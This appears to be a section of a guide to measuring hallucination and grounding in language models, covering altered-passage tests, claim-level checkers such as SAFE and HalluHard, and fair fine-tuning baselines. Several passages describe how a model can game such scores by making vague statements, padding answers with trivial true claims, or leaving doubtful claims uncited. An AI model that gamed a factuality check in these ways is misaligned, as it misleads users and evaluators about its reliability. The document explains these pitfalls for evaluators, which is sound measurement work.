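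A log should record what each edit changed. When Fasolino asked for altered numbers in three passages, the program altered all three only 6% of the time, because many passages contained no suitable number. A worse fault in an earlier version of the experiment was that the supposedly clean condition included an altered passage.

Poorly altered passages can also make models look more resistant to the supplied text than they are. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In the 2021 study, models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time after a simple name swap. In the 2024 study, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

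### Keeping the items out of training data

Publishing a few examples lets outsiders judge a test while the rest stays private. Colelough and colleagues released a small sample and required people to request access to the full set. When a tester runs a model through an online service, the provider still receives the private questions, so its terms on storing customer data and training on it also affect whether the questions stay private.

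*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a question online does not prove that a model memorized it. The study also tests whether accuracy drops when questions are reworded or describe a person or thing without naming it. In a document test, the no-document condition can serve as a regular check for leaks. If a new model's score without documents jumps on old items but not on newly written ones of similar difficulty, the old items have probably leaked.

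Templates reduce the work of writing new items, because a program can generate new versions of an article. Each MemoReason article has rules that any replacement must satisfy. For example, the injured and the dead must still add up to the total number of casualties, and events must stay in order. Replacing only half of the details is a different test, because real and invented facts then conflict. When Tighidet and colleagues tested models this way, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details approached 50% and partly recovered beyond it.

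### When the document contradicts a known fact

If the altered passage puts Gödel's birth in Olomouc, researchers disagree about what a good model should do. Three of the tests above would grade the same responses in three different ways:

| Response to the altered passage | PFaithBench | Setiawan | Fasolino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Olomouc" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "Brno" | Failure | Failure | Success |
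| "I don't know" | Failure | Success | Failure |

The argument for following the document is that it is often the better authority. A shop's current returns policy should override whatever a model remembers about returns, and a question about a novel should get the novel's answer. FaithEval, a benchmark of 4,992 items according to *aiXamine* (2025), is built on this view. Some of its passages lack the answer, some contradict each other, and some contradict common sense. For the last kind, the model has to answer as the passage does. Bang and colleagues note that this requirement is in tension with developers' emphasis on factual accuracy, and that models often revert to common knowledge. On PFaithBench, Gemma 4 31B gave the expected answer to 85% of questions with the original passages but 42% with the altered ones.

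The case against accepting an answer that repeats an altered fact is that it misinforms the user, and that someone may have tampered with the document. Setiawan's models answered 41.6% of the altered questions even when told to abstain if the text was insufficient, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. But the prompt also told them to use only the text. They could have detected the error only from oddities in the passage or from their own knowledge, and without documents they answered just 12% of these questions correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore instructions, though it is a good reason not to rely on small models to catch false documents.

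Adding a check against the model's own memory cut the 41.6% to 13.3%. It also made the models abstain on about half of the questions they had answered correctly with the right passages.

Fasolino calls a model "fooled" if it was right with the clean passages but not with the altered ones, so the label also covers abstentions. The fooled rate reached 72% when all three passages were altered, but much of that came from models declining to answer. Only 15% of all the answers in that condition contained an altered detail, and 63% were abstentions.

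*Task Matters* (2025) finds that the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task requires the document or the model's memory, so no single rule suits every test. Following the document is a sensible default for an assistant that works from a company's own records. For a public service that uses documents of mixed quality, the most useful response would report the conflict, for example "The passage gives Olomouc, but Gödel was born in Brno." None of the three tests grades that response separately, and a prompt that forbids outside knowledge rules it out.

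A tester can also avoid the dispute by leaving out passages that defy common sense. *Thomson* (2026), whose evaluation is aimed at legal practice, does this with FaithEval, keeping its unanswerable and contradictory passages. Invented documents also avoid the dispute, since they contradict nothing the model knows. If altered facts stay in the test, the prompt should state the same rule that the grader applies, and the report should give the score on them separately. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, argue that keeping to a supplied text is partly a matter of following instructions. An average over all five conditions would mix instruction-following with the tendency to make things up.

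## Checking each claim against its source

The supplied passage may support only some of the sentences in an answer, so testers usually check each claim separately.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims, so that each can be checked separately.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. Find the text that bears on the claim, which may be in a supplied document, a cited source or the results of a web search.
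4. Judge whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does not cover it.
5. Combine the judgements into a score for the whole answer.

Suppose the passage is again "Kurt Gödel was born in Brno in 1906. His father managed a textile factory, and in 1924 Gödel moved to Vienna to study." A model writes: "Gödel was born in Brno in 1906. He moved to Vienna in 1926, and his mother was called Marianne."

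| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Kurt Gödel was born in Brno | Supported |
| Kurt Gödel was born in 1906 | Supported |
| Kurt Gödel moved to Vienna in 1926 | Contradicted |
| Kurt Gödel's mother was called Marianne | Absent |

The passage supports two of the four claims, so the answer scores 50% and fails under an all-or-nothing rule. Gödel's mother was called Marianne, so a tester checking factual correctness instead of grounding would accept the last claim and raise the score to 75%. The answer would still fail the all-or-nothing rule because the year is wrong.

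Reporting contradicted and absent claims separately helps, because a claim may be marked "absent" only because a search missed the right page. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system for checking answers about company filings, distinguishes the two when judging claims but combines them in its hallucination rate.

An all-or-nothing rule becomes harsher as answers get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time and one with 20 claims about 36%. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way, so a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would fail almost two-thirds of fully supported 20-claim answers. The rule suits a legal filing, where one invented case can do serious damage, better than a first draft that someone will edit.

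The choice of denominator can also change how models rank. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest rate per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and each refusal counted as a response without an error. Excluding refusals would raise its per-response rate to about 3.1%.

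### When splitting changes the meaning

Carelessly splitting an answer into claims can turn a true sentence into a false claim. For example, "One early biography wrongly dated Gödel's birth to 1908" might become "Gödel was born in 1908". The split can also drop conditions and hedges.

Splitting can also hide an error. "Gödel moved to Vienna because his father lost the factory job" might become "Gödel moved to Vienna" and "Gödel's father worked at a factory". The passage supports both claims, but neither includes the invented reason, so it never gets checked. Someone should compare a sample of the claims with the original answer to find statements that the splitter distorted or left out.

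The number of claims also depends on the splitter. If "born in Brno in 1906" counts as one claim, the example answer has one supported claim out of three, and its score drops from 50% to 33%. Every model's answers should therefore go through the same splitter with the same prompt, as they do in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Saying little, and padding

The share of supported claims measures precision, so a model can raise it by avoiding anything specific. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained several small models to answer with citations. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B, reached a hallucination rate of zero according to an automatic checker, but it produced no citations in English and made noncommittal statements instead of factual claims.

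The opposite trick is to add easy claims. Adding six statements such as "Gödel had a father" to the example answer would raise its score from 50% to 80%, even though both faulty claims would remain.

A common remedy is to add a recall term. With *S* supported claims out of *n*, and *K* as the number of supported claims a good answer should have,

precision = *S* / *n*

recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

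F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table applies this with *K* = 4. The last column counts how many of four required facts the answer gets right: Gödel's birthplace, his birth year, the year he moved to Vienna and his father's job.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@4 | All supported? | Required facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.50 | No | 2 of 4 |
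| "Gödel lived in Vienna at some point" | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.40 | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| Original plus six easy claims | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.89 | No | 2 of 4 |
| All four required facts | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1.00 | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The recall term corrects the score of the vague answer but increases the reward for padding, because it counts supported claims whether or not they are needed. A list of required facts solves both problems and also reveals missing content, but someone has to write a list for every question. Where that is impractical, a tester can at least discard irrelevant and repeated claims before scoring.

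An *eligibility check* guards against empty answers with less work. Before checking any claims, a grader decides whether the response does what the user asked. If it doesn't, it fails, even if everything in it is true. For example, "Gödel lived in Vienna at some point" should fail this check.

### From FActScore to full-text checking

The method became popular with *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had models write short biographies, then split each biography into "atomic facts" and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported facts per response, excluding abstentions, so a model loses no points for abstaining when it has little information about a person.

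SAFE, developed by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes up to five queries and uses the results to judge whether the claim is supported. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. The paper that introduced SAFE also introduced the F1@K metric.

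*VeriScore*, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice and opinions. When it splits a sentence into claims, it also uses the neighbouring sentences so that the claims keep their context. Researchers have since also used it as a training reward.

SAFE reads only the snippets on a search results page. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, so SAFE may reject a true claim. An ambiguous snippet may also lead it to accept a false one. Fan and colleagues' own checker opens web pages and PDFs.

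Other recent systems change the judging step. Guo and colleagues sort claims into six types and check each type differently. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, the system finds the underlying numbers in the filing's tables, repeats the calculation and allows a difference of up to 0.5%. An ordinary entailment model often fails on such claims even when given the right page.

In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hide the answer from the checker. One copy of a model turns each claim into a question and an answer, such as "In what year did Gödel move to Vienna?" and "1926". Another copy gets only the question and the documents, and should reply "1924", which exposes the error. This prevents a plausible claim from swaying the checker, but the last step compares two short answers, so "Brno" and "Brünn" can again be counted as different answers even though they name the same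 city. Li and colleagues concentrate on numbers, which are easier to compare.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A model may cite a source that does not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references and found that 14% of DeepSeek's and 95% of Hunyuan's were invalid. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 across ten models. Given the same prompts, the two GPT-5 models produced about 3,300 and 3,600 references, while the other eight each produced between 5,400 and 9,100. Haiku may therefore have supplied as many real references as GPT-5-mini despite its higher fabrication rate, so a report should give the number of valid references as well as the rate.

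The source may exist but not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA required answers that would not change over time. A checker that only confirms that the paper exists would miss this error.

The source may also support the claim but be the wrong one to rely on. A company's original annual report can support a profit figure that the company later restated, and a withdrawn medical guideline can support a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. Comparing the claim with the cited text does not reveal this problem, so the tester needs a rule for which sources to accept. When filings conflict, Guo and colleagues' system uses the most recent one and flags the conflict.

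### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. On the questions written for SAFE, the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate had fallen to about 1% even without web access. HalluHard has 950 starting questions:

- 250 on law, mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with 50 that a language model wrote from past bar exams
- 250 on research papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000
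- 250 on medical guidelines published before 2023
- 200 on programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir

Domain experts reviewed the questions. After the tested model answers a question, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question in law, research and medicine comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

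The checker extracts claims that cite a source and attribute content to it. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. Programming answers rarely have citations, so a model with web search reads the whole response and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

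To limit costs, Fan and colleagues tested 100 questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and all 200 programming questions, and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models they ran both with and without web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
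| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the start of 2026. The averages also mix two units, because the first three columns are shares of claims and the programming column is a share of whole responses.

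Web search helped most in research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming, where the rates rose slightly. The research questions show what search changed. Subtracting the claims with a faulty reference from all hallucinated claims leaves those with a correct reference but unsupported content:

| Model (research questions) | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported content |
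|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references from both models. But even with search, the source did not support about half of GPT-5.2's claims with correct references, compared with about a quarter of Opus's. Fan and colleagues think this is because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Opus may therefore have done better partly because it cited sources it could read, which might not be an improvement for someone who needs the original research.

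*GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from online search, which seems to conflict with these results, but it tested different models on a different task. And search helps with references only if the model looks up the sources it names.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The models saw their own earlier answers, and on the research questions they repeated 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer, depending on the model. Rates fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

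Reasoning helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, although it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

HalluHard's rates include more than invented sources, because its legal instructions tell the checker to treat a real case with the wrong year as a faulty reference. The checker also skips claims without a citation, so a model could lower its rate by leaving its doubtful claims uncited. Checking a fixed number of claims per answer does not remove the incentive to be vague or to pad, because a random sample has the same expected share of supported claims as the full answer. Fan and colleagues argue, however, that it keeps short, uninformative answers from gaining an advantage.

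### What a FACTS Grounding score means

Google's FACTS Grounding, first released in December 2024, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to rely only on the document. It has 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Language-model judges first check whether a response is eligible, then decide whether the document supports everything in it. The score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges.

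Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% on this test, but the share of its claims that were supported could therefore be much higher. If a typical response had ten claims, a score near 60% would be consistent with about 95% of claims being supported. The score cannot be compared with HalluHard's rates, which are calculated per claim.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google built the wider set of FACTS tests and that a Google model leads it. The private questions reduce the risk that developers tune their models to the test, and Google accepts models from other companies. However, Google still chose the tasks and the scoring rules.

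### RAGTruth and the checkers

RAGTruth (2024) tests checkers rather than the models that write answers. It contains responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models to three tasks: answering questions from web passages, summarizing news articles, and describing businesses from structured records. People marked every span that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and labelled each one as evident or subtle. A checker must decide whether a response contains any such span.

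The test set has 900 responses for each task. People found errors in 160 of the question-answering responses, 204 of the summaries and 579 of the business descriptions. F1 here combines precision and recall in the same way as token F1, but it is applied to flagged responses. Any published F1 has to be compared with the score of a checker that flags every response, which would be 30% on questions, 37% on summaries and 78% on business descriptions.

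Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, compared many checkers on the test set. The first row of this table is calculated from the counts above, and all figures are averages over the three tasks:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every response | 34.9 | 100 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
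| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim as in FActScore | 53.3 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a database built from the source | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |
| RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 82.4 | 74.4 | 78.0 |

Splitting the response into claims scored about 4 points higher than using a single prompt. Vukovic and colleagues' own database method did better because it raised fewer false alarms, but it used roughly five times as much input text. RAG-HAT had the best score, although it missed about a quarter of the faulty responses. All the responses come from models several generations old, and current models' errors may be harder to catch.

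Labelled examples can also help without fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the AI company Vectara describes FaithJudge, a language-model grader given examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Vectara built its newer hallucination leaderboard around this grader because of the limits of existing detectors.

### Exact and looser matching of values

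A string rule can check some claims with less computation by extracting names and numbers from an answer and looking for them in the source. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, tested two versions of this rule on RAGTruth. One accepted only exact matches. The other also accepted similar strings and checked whether related figures added up. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells software for building AI agents, and the paper promotes the company's approach, although they tested a simplified public implementation instead of the commercial product.

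| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.551 | 0.627 |
| Exact, similar and arithmetic matching | 0.415 | 0.842 | 0.556 | 0.640 |
| Flag every response | 0.349 | 1 | 0.518 | 0.5 |

Looser matching made almost no difference, and neither rule did much better than flagging everything. On business descriptions, the looser rule had an F1 of 0.776, which Răduță and colleagues describe as strong, but flagging all 900 descriptions would have scored 0.783. On summaries, it scored 0.341, below the 0.370 from flagging everything. Its AUROC was above 0.5 on every task, so the underlying score carries some information, but the F1 figures are poor evidence of that.

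They also report a result that does not favour the company's method. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, used as judges, each had an AUROC of about 0.84, far above the string rules. Averaging a judge's score with the looser rule's score performed slightly worse than the judge's score alone.

Looser matching is riskier for numbers than for names. A transposed amount such as €1,243.56 looks very similar to €1,234.56, so a rule that accepts similar strings needs a separate, stricter test for numbers.

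### How far to trust an automatic checker

Automatic checkers are better at confirming that a reference is correct than at deciding whether it supports a claim. Two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten HalluHard research answers. HalluHard's checker agreed with their joint labels on 97.0% of the references and on 87.9% of the judgements about whether a reference supported the claim. For SAFE, another automatic checker, the figures were 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on references and 92.5% on support.

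The sample is so small that the 6-point gap between the two checkers on content judgements amounts to only seven or eight claims. The percentages may also overstate how well both checkers perform, because they do not adjust for chance agreement as kappa does. This matters when one label is very common, as in Opus 4.5's research answers without search, where 84% of the claims were unsupported.

Checkers also make more errors on certain kinds of claim. Guo and colleagues' checker had an F1 of 91.4% on financial claims, but it caught only 71.4% of wrong numbers that were within 5% of the right one. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused 52% of its false alarms, so a model that hedges more after fine-tuning could appear to hallucinate more.

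The human-labelled sample for each model needs enough numbers, hedged statements and calculated figures to measure the checker's error rate on each. People should also read the full answers in that sample, because the checker's accuracy on extracted claims doesn't account for claims the splitter missed.

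## Setting up a fair comparison with fine-tuning baselines

A reliable grader or claim checker scores one model. To attribute a change in that score to fine-tuning, a tester also needs a baseline that differs from the fine-tuned model in as few ways as possible. The baseline can be another model or the same model with a different prompt. A good baseline is hard to find because fine-tuning usually changes several things at once.

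### What training can change

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of questions with short answers, and one of them asks where Kurt Gödel was born. Any of these may change:

- *Answer format.* The model used to write "Kurt Gödel was born in Brno" and now writes "Brno".
- *Willingness to answer.* It used to reply "I don't know" and now names a city, right or wrong.
- *Facts stored.* It did not know the birthplace and learned it from the training examples.
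- *Facts recalled.* It learned the birthplace in pretraining but gave it only for some wordings of the question. It now gives it for most of them.
- *Length.* It used to add a sentence about Gödel's family and no longer does, so it makes fewer claims that could be false.

All five can move a score, but only new or better-recalled facts give the model more correct answers to offer. Different baselines help to separate them:

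| Baseline | What a lead over this baseline suggests |
|---|---|
| The untouched model with the same prompt | Training had some effect, with all five changes mixed together |
| The untouched model, shown a few example answers | Training did more than teach the format and length |
| A model trained on the same format without the new facts | The facts themselves made a difference |
| A model trained on the same amount of other data | This particular data mattered, not just further training |
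| The untouched model, instructed to abstain when unsure | Training improved abstention more than the instruction did |
| The untouched model with retrieved documents | Training works better than looking the facts up |

The example answers in the second row should come from questions outside the test, so that they show the format without revealing any test answers. This baseline needs only a longer prompt, so there is seldom a good reason to leave it out.

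### A 17-point gain with one more correct answer

Here is an invented result, in which each figure is a percentage of all questions:

| Model | Exact match | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| After training | 37 | 39 | 61 | 0 |

For every hundred questions, the trained model gave only one more correct answer than before and 14 more wrong ones, yet its exact-match score rose by 17 points. The score rose because the model had learned to answer in a few words. After training, 37 of its 39 correct answers matched a reference answer exactly, compared with 20 of 38 before.

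The net score fell from −9 to −22. The trained model is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1/14 of the credit for a correct one, or about 0.07 points, and few users would penalize errors so lightly.

Two more runs of the untouched model, also invented, show where the changes came from:

| Model | Exact match | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20 | 38 | 47 | 15 |
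| Untouched, with example answers | 35 | 38 | 48 | 14 |
| Untouched, with example answers and told to answer everything | 36 | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 37 | 39 | 61 | 0 |

The examples raise exact match by 15 points without adding a correct answer. The instruction to answer everything adds one correct answer and 13 wrong ones. Fine-tuning adds one more point of exact match, so a better prompt would have raised the score almost as much. If the fine-tuned model had been correct on 50% of the questions, the format and the extra guessing in the third row could not have explained the gain.

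### How much of a real gain was format

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in released models trained with reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Developers often cite higher scores on general multiple-choice tests as a sign that such training also helps outside mathematics.

Some scripts that score these tests look for the answer only inside a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. On one question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put B in a box. Such a script marks only the trained model's answer correct, though both models chose B.

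Lyu scored the same outputs again with a script that accepts a stated answer in either place. The part of the gain that disappears is the format gain:

format gain = gain with the original script − gain with the second script

Across four pairs of 7B models and three benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the second script scored the responses, so answer format accounted for 82% of the gain that the original scripts reported. Format's share was 77% when language models, rather than the second script, scored a sample of the responses. Prompting the models to box their answers helped only a little, since format still accounted for 79% of the gain.

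Readers cannot discount every published gain by four-fifths. For a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. The measured gain also depends on the scoring script. On identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains from public scripts differed by a median of 15 points.

The tests were multiple choice, so the 82% may not apply to free-form factual answers, but the method still applies. A tester can score the stored answers once with exact match and once with a grader that people have checked on both models' answers. In the invented example, the gain is 17 points with exact match and 1 point with the grader, so 16 of the 17 points come from format. This check requires no new training or answers.

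### Giving both models the same examples

Models that have only been pretrained need example answers in their prompts more than other models do. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, includes examples for these models but not for their instruction-tuned versions. Without examples, a low score could mean that a pretrained model lacked the facts or didn't understand the format. The pretrained models, given examples, already followed the format moderately well. Instruction tuning improved their format only marginally but raised their factual scores substantially, so most of the factual gain probably did not come from better formatting.

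A stricter design would test both models with and without examples, because examples can affect what a model recalls as well as how it phrases an answer. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it already knew and another on facts it did not. They counted a fact as known if the original model gave it in response to at least one of several prompts. These are the exact-match scores on one set of questions:

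| Training facts | Without examples in the prompt | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | 40.30% | 43.45% |
| Unknown | 28.25% | 41.55% |
| Gap | 12.05 points | 1.90 points |

Testing without examples suggests that training on unknown facts did serious damage, while testing with examples suggests that the model could still produce most of the answers. Both results are useful, because the first describes what users get if they ask plain questions and the second is closer to what the model still knows. Because the answers were scored by exact match, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from better recall rather than better wording.

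The format of the training data also affects what a test can detect. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports that the match between the training and test formats was a good predictor of how well fine-tuning worked. Question-answer pairs were generally the most effective training format, and Wikipedia-style articles were much less effective. A model trained on an article about Gödel may therefore fail a direct question about his birthplace but complete a sentence about it correctly. To find out whether training stored a fact, a tester should ask for it in more than one form.

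### Training on other data

The tester needs a second trained model to control for the effects of training itself, which can make a model give wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. A prompt with examples does not control for these effects.

The developer can teach the format without the facts by training on questions that the original model already answers correctly, with its answers rewritten in the desired style. The developer can control for the effect of further training in general by using the same settings to train on the same number of question-answer pairs, of similar length, about another subject. If a model trained on chemistry questions improves as much on a history test as one trained on history questions, the history facts did not cause the improvement.

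Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come close to an ideal version of this design in *Stick to What You Know*. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on three sets of responses, using the same training settings each time. The sets shared the same prompts, and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They were meant to differ only in the share of factual claims already within the base model's knowledge, which was 100%, 50% or 0%. The researchers could not hold length constant, however. Responses averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% set and 12.6 in the 0% set, so length might explain some of the difference in results.

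The same study compares its models with Alibaba's official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, which outperformed them. Becker and colleagues call this comparison "not controlled" because the official model had different and more extensive training and might have seen the test questions. The same warning applies to any study that compares its own fine-tuned model with a finished commercial one.

### Separating abstention from knowledge

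A tester can check whether a model can answer more questions correctly or just answers more selectively by asking every question twice, once allowing abstention and once requiring an answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, testing Qwen3 8B before and after reinforcement learning that penalized false statements. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8% when the model could abstain, but accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% when it had to answer.

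The training therefore changed when the model answered but had almost no effect on how many facts it could produce. The first test alone might have suggested that the model had learned more, and the second alone that training had no effect. Both versions received the same instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the drop in wrong answers. A better-worded instruction might have narrowed the gap.

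Response length needs a similar check. In biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the dropped claims were false. For one baseline, Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the more factual of two responses, using only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10%. Otherwise, the model could have learned to prefer a certain length.

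A retrieval baseline serves a more practical purpose, because a company may be able to supply documents instead of training a model. The comparison is fair only if the same model, before fine-tuning, answers the same questions with the documents. If the company could do both, the tester should also try the fine-tuned model with retrieval.

### The Licensing Oracle comparison

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) propose a system that checks a model's claims against a database and blocks those it cannot confirm. To show that training is not enough to prevent hallucination, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on questions about rivers, each with five possible answers.

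| Model | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untouched | 7,839 | 1,310 | 16.7% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to recall facts | 17,725 | 1,499 | 8.5% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 1,527 | 8.6% |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning reduced accuracy, possibly because the model forgot facts it had known. The figures do not support that conclusion, mainly because the two versions of Gemma answered different numbers of questions.

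Ackermann and Emanuilov trained Gemma on "the entire dataset" of 17,726 questions and tested it on all but one of them. They tested the untouched model on 7,839 questions but do not explain how they chose them. If those questions are part of the dataset, they could include all, some or none of the fine-tuned model's 1,499 correct answers. Its accuracy on them could therefore be anything from 0% to 19.1%, a range that includes the untouched model's 16.7%. If the 7,839 questions are a random sample of the dataset, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on them is probably close to 8.5%.

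The untouched model may instead have received all the questions and given readable answers to 7,839 of them. In that case, its accuracy on the full set would be 1,310 out of 17,726, or 7.4%, and fine-tuning would have raised it slightly. The paper is ambiguous here, because it describes accuracy as a share of questions "attempted" but gives a formula that divides by all questions. Other counts are also hard to explain. For example, the paper also reports that one system answered 23,781 questions, which is more than the dataset contains.

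Both scores are also lower than random guessing would give. With five options, a model that had forgotten everything about rivers and guessed would get about 20%, or 3,545 of the 17,725 questions, so forgetting alone cannot explain a score of 8.5%. The prompt may have omitted the options, the scoring script may have failed to parse many answers, or the model may have favoured options in positions where the right answer was rare.

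That last explanation is plausible because the right answers are spread unevenly across the option positions. A copy of the dataset's page, *Licensing Oracle (experiments)*, shows 100 questions, and the right answer is the last option in 80 of them. On these 100 questions, a model that always chose the last option would score 80% without using any facts about rivers, and one that always chose the first would score 2%. If the training prompts listed the options in this order, even a model that learned only this pattern should have scored well above 8.5%. A fault in the training or scoring therefore seems more likely than a loss of knowledge.

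A significance test would not have revealed any of this, because a large sample reduces random error but does not make two different sets of questions comparable. If the two sets were separate random samples, the difference between 16.7% and 8.5% would have a *z* score of about 17, far above the usual threshold of about 2.

The retrieval comparison has a different problem. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 50.1% to 89.5%, but Ackermann and Emanuilov did not fine-tune Gemini or test Gemma with retrieval, so the results cannot show whether retrieval works better than fine-tuning for either model.

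The experiment shows only that one version of Gemma, trained once with one set of settings, scored very low on questions from its own training data. It does not show that fine-tuning made Gemma less accurate. It also does not show that fine-tuning made Gemma hallucinate more, because the published table does not separate wrong answers from abstentions and unreadable responses. Ackermann and Emanuilov have released the models and their outputs, so anyone can compare the two versions on the questions they share.

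A useful next step would be to test the fine-tuned model in exactly the format it saw in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) includes a control of this kind, using copies of Qwen3 14B fine-tuned with different numbers of relevant documents. When tested without documents, the copy trained with eight relevant documents scored 58.4%, compared with 64.7% for the copy trained with no relevant documents. Being unused to prompts without documents did not explain the first copy's lower score, because the gap grew from 6.3 to 7.5 points when the prompt contained eight irrelevant documents, the format in which the second copy had trained.

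### Overlap between training and test questions

Testing a model on facts from its training data is a reasonable way to find out whether it stored them. The questions should be worded differently from the training text, because a model can memorize a string of words without being able to use the fact in another context. Testing whether the model has become more reliable on other facts also requires questions about facts that were not in the training data.

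The tester should assign whole rivers or source documents to either the training set or the test set, keeping all the questions about each one together. If the questions are split at random instead, two versions of the same question could end up in different sets. For example, the river dataset contains a question about the elevation of the Aapsta river's source twice, with the same right answer and slightly different wrong options. It also contains two wordings of a question about which river Agency Creek flows into.

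*OpenVetQA-gemma3-4b-v1*, the description page of a Gemma model fine-tuned on veterinary questions, reports a better procedure. The developer set aside some source documents for testing before generating any questions. On 146 questions from those documents, accuracy rose from 69.18% before fine-tuning to 77.40% after. The model could not have memorized these questions in training, though other documents might have contained the same facts. Part of the gain could also come from learning the answer format.

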